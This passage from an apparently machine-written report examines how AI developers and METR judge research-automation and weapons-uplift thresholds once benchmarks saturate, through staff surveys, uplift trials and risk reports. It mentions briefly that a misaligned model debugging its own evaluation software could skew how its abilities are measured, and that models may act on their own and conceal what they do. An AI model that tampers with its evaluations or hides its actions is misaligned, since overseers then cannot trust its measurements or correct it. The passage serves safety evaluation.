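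The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. This probably didn't change the verdict on such weak papers, but it could if future papers are closer to the standard.

An even more important objection is that a model can speed up dangerous work without being able to do all of it. Suppose AI does four-fifths of a project almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. The project then takes about a fifth of the time, although the model couldn't have finished it alone. In practice, the speed-up would be smaller because people also have to check the AI's work, and InnovationEval shows why they can't skip this.

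By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was already using 3.1 agent-workdays for each workday of human labour, though high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. AISI's *Technical primer* likewise notes that people still set priorities and judge results. It warns that automating research could nonetheless bring dangerous cyber and biological capabilities sooner, and faster than evaluators can measure them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at roughly twice their earlier rate. That estimate also suggests that partial automation matters.

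How much a model's failures at open-ended work should reassure a developer depends on the capability threshold. Poor research judgement is directly relevant if the threshold is full automation of a researcher's job, but a model with poor judgement might still reach a threshold defined as a large speed-up in research.

For hacking, the gap between benchmarks and real work may be narrower, because an attacker can usually see whether an exploit worked. In a controlled test described by Bogaart and colleagues, GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It identified the flaws from fixes that hadn't yet reached users. A model that couldn't design a useful research project might still be very good at building such attacks.

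### What changes when a model passes

In the invented example at the start, failing the suite lowered the chance that the model had the capability from 20% to about 1.4%, while passing a suite that most incapable models also pass raised it only to 21%. A near-perfect score therefore removes the developer's reason for thinking the risk is very low without providing more than a very slight reason to think it is high.

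The developer can then look for other evidence. Suppose it runs an open-ended trial that 95% of incapable models fail. Because the tasks are hard and the elicitation is imperfect, 30% of capable models fail too. If the developer's model fails, the estimated chance that it has the capability drops from 21% to about 8%. That supports an argument for safety, but a much weaker one than the developer lost, because the remaining chance is more than five times as high.

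## Deciding when the benchmark can no longer rule a capability out

When a new model passes the suite, its developer still has to decide which safeguards the model needs. The developer can treat the threshold as crossed, build harder tasks, use other evidence to argue that the model lacks the capability, or assess the overall risk instead of asking whether the model has the capability. Developers usually combine these options, and the best combination depends on how much harm would come from wrongly ruling the capability out or wrongly assuming the model has it.

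### Treating the threshold as crossed

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which were stronger than those it had applied to any earlier model. They included filters against requests for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic applied them because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. It had not established that the model could do this, and it kept investigating.

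OpenAI made a similar choice about hacking in February 2026. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had High cyber capability, but it couldn't rule that out. It therefore released the model with safeguards for that level, including automated monitoring and restricted access to the more sensitive uses.

Suppose that needless safeguards do one unit of harm, through blocked customers and engineering time, and that releasing a capable model without safeguards does an expected 50 units. If *p* is the chance that the model has the capability, the expected harm is 50*p* without safeguards and 1 − *p* with them. The two are equal when *p* is 1/51, or about 2%, so safeguards are worthwhile above that. In the invented example from the start, a model that failed the suite had a 1.4% chance of having the capability, so the developer could reasonably leave the safeguards off. A model that passed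 the suite and then failed an open-ended trial had a chance of about 8%, so it should have them. When a benchmark can no longer rule the capability out, the right decision can change even if the model doesn't have the capability.

As a precaution, Anthropic treats its recent models as able to help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons, although it finds this hard to establish. This also lets it spend less time on whether a model has crossed the threshold, once the matching safeguards are in place. The drawback for users is that safeguards can block harmless requests, as the cyber filters on Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes do.

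This only works if the safeguards exist. For the AI R&D-4 threshold, full automation of an entry-level researcher's job, Anthropic's old policy required ASL-3 security and a written case explaining how the company had dealt with the risk of models pursuing misaligned goals. Anthropic could provide both. The next threshold, AI R&D-5, was a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. It required, at a minimum, security against theft by states, and Anthropic had not worked out the other safeguards in detail. Treating that threshold as crossed might have meant halting development. Filters on the public version would also not stop a model from speeding up research inside the company.

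Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each critical capability level, which should give it time to take precautions before a model reaches that level. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for one of the cyber levels. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the level itself, but it began testing more often and sped up its work on safeguards. Such an alert gives advance warning only once. If the tests behind it saturate, every later model triggers it, and Google DeepMind then needs other evidence to tell which model has reached the critical level.

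### Building harder tasks

Harder tasks would give the developer new failures to cite. For the 40-hour threshold, it could use the set of 30 independent 40-hour tasks proposed earlier. If two experts complete each task, timing them takes

30 × 2 × 40 = 2,400 hours.

At $100 an hour this costs $240,000, which a large developer can easily afford, but time is the bigger problem. Ten experts working full-time would need six weeks even if none of them failed, and horizons grow by about 25% in six weeks if they double every 4.3 months. Writing and checking the tasks takes even longer. METR, for example, went 28 weeks without a reliable suite for the best models.

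A developer can save some of this time by using work its staff have already done. Anthropic's second research suite contains scaled-down versions of its researchers' past projects, along with tasks based on training materials for alignment research. But scaled-down projects are shorter, and the developer most needs long tasks.

Short deadlines also led Anthropic to use Opus 4.6 to debug the software for the model's own evaluations. A misaligned model could use that role to influence the measurement of its abilities, though Anthropic didn't think this was a significant danger with Opus 4.6. Anthropic wrote that it might build more long tasks, but might also have to rely more on expert judgement, as it already did for biological risks.

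### From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

Anthropic had already begun to rely on judgement in November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 on the second research suite. Anthropic considered AI R&D-4 ruled out for any model scoring below 0.6. The LessWrong user wunan quotes the researcher Hjalmar Wijk, who noted that all of Anthropic's AI research tests were close to saturation and that the model's heaviest users at the company reported a median twofold productivity gain. Wijk suspected that they were overestimating the gain, but he thought Anthropic had provided very little evidence against an imminent, dramatic acceleration of AI research.

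Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 was below the AI R&D-4 threshold because the model lacked the broad, coherent and collaborative problem-solving of a human research engineer. It admitted that confident rule-outs were becoming "increasingly difficult". It also promised to write the risk report required at that threshold for every later, more capable model, whether or not the model had reached it.

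The next such model arrived less than three months later. These are the best or average scores that Anthropic reported for Opus 4.6, with its estimate of the expert time that each pass mark represents:

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Pass mark | Expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second research suite | 0.612 | 0.6 | Not given |
| Making kernels faster | 427-fold | 100-fold | 1 to 8 hours |
| Speeding up language model training | 34-fold | 4-fold | 4 to 8 hours |
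| Text-based reinforcement learning | 0.975 | 0.9 | 8 hours |
| Four-legged robot | 22 | 12 | 4 hours |
| Forecasting, hard version (lower is better) | 5.86 | 5.3 | Not given |
| Compiler, complex tests | 66% | 90% | 40 hours |
| SWE-bench Verified, hard subset | 21.2 of 45 | 22.5 of 45 | Over 1 hour |

Only two results directly compare the model with a working week (40 hours) of expert effort. The model missed the 40-hour mark on the compiler but passed it on the kernel task with the experimental scaffold.

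Anthropic wrote that most of its automated tests no longer provided useful evidence for ruling a capability out and that it would probably stop running them. It could still have cited the last row as a failure, but choosing that result after seeing the rest would have been cherry-picking. Opus 4.6 fell little more than one problem short of solving half of the 45 hard SWE-bench problems, and if three of them were impossible, it solved more than half of the others.

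Anthropic called its position a "gray zone" and said the case for ruling out AI R&D-4 was more tenuous than for any previous model. It expected, with high probability, that models in the near future could cross the threshold. As promised, it also wrote a Sabotage Risk Report for Opus 4.6. This made the threshold decision less important, because Anthropic was already meeting the main requirements for a model that had crossed it. METR (2026) published a review of the report in March and found its evidence generally clear.

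### The Opus 4.6 staff survey

Because the benchmarks were saturated, Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff. It thought measuring a model's effect on real research could be more efficient, and ultimately more accurate, than building a fixed set of tasks. Earlier surveys had covered only the heaviest users, whose work might be unusually easy to automate, so this time Anthropic also included people in infrastructure and maintenance roles. It acknowledged that people who use a model less also know less about what it can do.

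The main question was whether three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools could make Opus 4.6 a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Of the 16 people who answered, eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who had said it was likely or already true. Several of them had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this view, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic concluded that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

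The follow-up was reasonable, but it could only move the result in one direction. Suppose three people had thought the question described an easier job than it did, and three others had thought it described a harder one. Contacting only those who gave high answers would correct the first three mistakes but not the other three.

The answer options were a bigger problem, because the lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 45% would give the same result as 16 who put it at 1%. With a break-even point of 2%, safeguards would be warranted only on the first group's estimate.

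Anthropic also hadn't decided beforehand how many positive answers would count against a rule-out. It broadly expected a model at the threshold to receive "many" of them from most or all parts of the company. Five out of 16 is 31%, and readers could disagree about whether that is many.

The sample was also small. If the 16 had been a random sample and all had answered "unlikely" from the start, up to 17% of the staff could still have disagreed, by the formula for a run of failures. A larger sample would reduce this uncertainty, but colleagues who use the same tools and talk to each other about them could still share the same mistake.

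The staff comments were more useful than the vote. Staff reported that Opus 4.6 couldn't manage its own work through a week-long task with the usual ambiguity, and that it struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new. But they also said it sometimes completed week-long entry-level tasks in less than a day with some human help. In internal usage data, Anthropic found a significant number of real research tasks that the model had failed and that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. These failures support the conclusion that the model lacks the capability, as benchmark failures do. Publishing a list of them, with the number of attempts, would have made a stronger case than the vote.

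### METR's review

Anthropic restated its case in its first Risk Report, arguing that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. On 8 May 2026, three months after the model came out, METR published an outside review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The review accepts Anthropic's conclusion but finds the evidence for it inadequate. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the evidence in the original report.

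Several of METR's objections concern the survey. METR considered the range from 0% to 50% far too wide, and its own trials had made it sceptical that people can judge AI's effect on their work. It especially doubted that they could judge what a model they had hardly used might do with better scaffolding. It also thought the wording might have influenced the answers. Anthropic had named the survey after the safety level in question and told respondents that the survey was one of the main inputs to the decision. In the table containing the main question, Anthropic asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

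METR also learned that one of the five people Anthropic contacted had never directly answered the question. Anthropic explained that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR considers it accurate to say that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer.

METR raised two further objections that would apply even to a perfect survey. First, Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for research in other fields, assuming that models would automate AI research before, say, dangerous biology. METR thought this assumption was likely correct but wanted an explicit argument for it. Second, AI could speed up progress dramatically without full automation, for example by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. METR was therefore uncertain whether ruling out full automation was enough to call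 the risk low.

METR agreed with the conclusion anyway, partly because of information Anthropic had shared privately, including examples of the model's mistakes. But it relied mostly on outside evidence, which included its own test results and the lack of any credible report, after months of use, that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of science. METR's time-horizon estimate couldn't rule out the 40-hour threshold, but automating a whole field of research is a much higher threshold, and the same measurements are more reassuring about it.

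The months of public use are good evidence, but they came after Anthropic released the model in February, so they could confirm the decision only in hindsight. The review also explicitly excludes Mythos Preview, which was already in use when the review came out.

METR sent Anthropic its list of disagreements in March and two versions of the review in April. In the published version, METR assumed that Anthropic would make two corrections to the Risk Report. One was to disclose that a respondent had not directly answered the main question. The other was to specify that the question was about "modest" scaffolding improvements, a word Anthropic had left out. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing from it.

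For future surveys, METR recommended including more respondents, wording questions neutrally, and describing how long each person had used the model. It suggested letting people give any percentage, or at least adding an option such as "under 1%". It also recommended tracking measures that might give earlier warning, such as the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms and the company's spending on research.

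### Replacing thresholds with an overall assessment

Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its policy the same month it released Opus 4.6. Anthropic must still address whether a model has crossed the listed thresholds, but it now puts more weight on how much risk remains after accounting for the model's capabilities, its behaviour and the safeguards.

The new policy also replaced AI R&D-4 with two thresholds. The first covers models that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive systems, and that have a moderate ability to act on their own and conceal what they do. Anthropic accepts that Mythos Preview and several earlier models meet this description, so it assesses the danger they pose instead of arguing that they lack these abilities. The second covers models that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. For AI research, this means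 compressing two years of progress into one.

This approach lets a developer respond to evidence unrelated to capability. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. A capability threshold wouldn't have reflected that change. The approach also addresses METR's point about partial automation, since the new threshold covers acceleration as well as replacement.

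But an overall assessment is harder to check than a threshold. A model either scores above 0.6 or doesn't, while "low" risk has no such definition, and a developer could keep calling the risk "low" as its models improve. Anthropic also described whether its models could replace an entry-level researcher as a gray zone, then stopped asking that question within weeks. The new question may well be better, but outsiders can't compare every model from Opus 4.5 to the latest against a single threshold.

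Mythos Preview was the first model that Anthropic assessed under the new policy. It saturated many of the objectively scored tests, so Anthropic relied on performance trends, which it called noisy and backward-looking, and on staff reports, which it called subjective. Anthropic's capability index showed faster progress than before, but the company attributed this to causes other than AI. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) describes another staff survey, in which one of 18 people thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any prior model.

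Anthropic gave two reasons for the same conclusion about Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, the Fable models with fewer restrictions. It saw no sustained doubling in its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI, and the models weren't close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers, "especially relatively senior ones". Until February, Anthropic had compared models with entry-level researchers, an easier standard to meet.

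| Model | Benchmark result | Main evidence used instead | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.604 on the second research suite (pass mark 0.6) | Judgement of its problem-solving, reports from heavy users | Confident rule-out "increasingly difficult" |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.612 on the same suite, and past most other marks | Survey of 16 staff | "Gray zone" |
| Mythos Preview | Saturated many objectively scored tests | Capability trend, staff reports | Less than for any prior model |
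| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Fable 5.1 beat Fable 5 on most capability tests | Pace of progress, comparison with Anthropic's researchers | Risk "low" |
| Fable 5.2 | Record 174 on the ECI | METR's tests of Mythos 5.2, the version with fewer restrictions | METR: full automation "unlikely" |

From the second row on, the evidence comes increasingly from inside Anthropic, where few outsiders can examine it.

### METR's assessment from inside Anthropic

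Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. The staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

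METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's capability index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the index gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9.

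According to Mowshowitz, an earlier Anthropic system card had estimated the acceleration at about 1.7, and adding recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9. Someone looking only at public models could have attributed the acceleration to a single jump at Mythos Preview.

Whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold depends on how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR guessed about 80%, with substantial uncertainty. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is 90% faster, and 80% of that increase is 72 percentage points, so AI alone would account for a factor of about 1.7. The same calculation turns the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 into 1.4 to 2.4. Anthropic's threshold of two is above the central estimate but within the interval, so this evidence can't rule out that Anthropic has crossed it. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already.

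The acceleration could also be smaller. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Either Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would make its recent progress look too fast, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where models improve fastest. However, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration.

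Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions, and list the types of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another team with the same access might therefore have reached a different conclusion, and readers can't judge how different.

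*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report, which show what such access can reveal. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

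METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning. This is the strongest argument for assessing risk separately from thresholds. If the conclusion that risk is low depends on a model being below a threshold, then an estimate of 1.97 that might actually be 2.1 puts that conclusion in doubt. A developer whose safety case doesn't depend on this can admit that the model may have crossed the threshold.

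### Trials, usage data and forecasts

For a threshold about acceleration, the most direct evidence is an uplift trial, in which researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare the results. Random assignment removes most of the wishful thinking that affects surveys. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower.

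Trials are slow, though, and becoming harder to run. METR published that result in July 2025, but it covered tools from early that year. When METR tried again, more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. In February, METR (2026) explained that this probably made its estimate of the speed-up too low, since the people who benefit most from AI are the most likely to stay away. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part. It also couldn't reliably measure the time spent on a task when a developer ran several agents at once. METR thought developers had probably become faster than in 2025, but considered its data very weak evidence of how much.

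Small changes in a trial can also hide differences between models. Anthropic had biology experts write a detailed protocol for making a difficult virus, with help from a model, and counted the critical errors:

| Model | Time allowed | Average critical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 2 days | 8.4 |
| Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 6.6 |
| Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 5.6 |

The errors fall steadily as the time increases, so the trial can't show whether Opus 4.5's users made fewer errors because it was more helpful than Opus 4.6 or because they had an extra day. Anthropic had also made the capability easier to rule out. It originally treated an average below 4.5 errors as an important warning, but lowered that limit to 1.8 after consulting experts. Opus 4.6 was above both limits, so the change didn't affect this result, but it would for a model averaging three errors.

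Usage data are quicker to collect. METR (2026) used a language model to estimate, from 5,305 records of coding sessions by seven of its staff, how long the work would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. But people choose which tasks to give an agent, and they may give it work they would otherwise have skipped, so these figures can greatly exceed the effect on their total output.

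Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied standard economic models to this figure and inferred that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. His estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

Surveys take only days, but METR (2026) warns that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses a fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported with Mythos Preview. Taken literally, this figure would mean that Anthropic benefits as much from AI as it would if its technical staff did everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings. Redwood Research considers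 this very unlikely and suggests that outside organisations run such surveys.

Expert forecasts are the quickest option, but recent ones have underestimated AI progress, which is the dangerous direction of error when ruling a capability out. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, while METR estimated a factor of about two for Anthropic. Cotra's forecast of time horizons also proved too low within two months. Experts can disagree about current models as well. When Anthropic asked three chemistry specialists to rate Mythos 5.1's help with weapons scenarios, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while the third gave it zero out of four.

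A forecast or survey can therefore be a reason to apply safeguards quickly, but it is a poor reason to leave them off. Trials deserve more weight for a threshold about acceleration, if the developer can finish one while the model is still current. They are less useful for the 40-hour threshold because they measure how much a model helps a person, not whether it can do a week's work alone.

### A checklist for the 40-hour threshold

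In the earlier example, the developer set its pass mark at half of a suite of two- to eight-hour tasks. If its new model completes 97 of the 100 tasks, the developer could take these steps in order.

1. **Compare the score with the pass mark.** If the model had scored below 50, the developer would check the failures for faulty tasks, cheating and poor elicitation, and could then keep the rule-out. At 97, the suite can't support one, and the chance that the model has the capability is about 21%.
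2. **Check the predecessor's margin.** With a three-month gap and a doubling time of 4.3 months, the predecessor's upper bound has to be below about 25 hours. If it was 30, the predecessor's results aren't enough.
3. **Apply the safeguards for now.** A chance of 21% is about ten times the break-even point of 2%. If the safeguards don't exist yet, the developer should delay the release and limit its own use of the model.
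4. **Test the model near the threshold.** The developer gives it 30 independent tasks of about 40 hours, having decided beforehand that ten or fewer successes will support a rule-out. With the earlier figures (5% of capable models and 97% of much weaker ones score that low), such a result would lower the chance from 21% to about 1.4%, which is where it stood when the old suite still worked.
5. **Collect other evidence while the tasks are in preparation.** Failing the open-ended trial lowers the chance from 21% to about 8%. Suppose staff would unanimously doubt an incapable model 80% of the time and a capable one 40% of the time. A unanimous survey would then lower it further, to about 4%, if its errors are independent of the trial's. The developer should let staff answer with any percentage, follow up high and low answers alike, and ask for particular week-long assignments that the model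 failed.
6. **Let an outside evaluator see the evidence.** The evaluator should be free to publish its conclusion and to disclose whether that conclusion depends on redacted material.
7. **Compare the result with the break-even point.** At 4%, the safeguards stay on. At 1.4%, the developer can remove them, provided that the reviewer found no serious fault in the tasks.
8. **Set an expiry date.** If the new tests put the model's upper bound at 25 hours, development at the usual pace would raise it to 40 in about three months, and the developer should test again before then.
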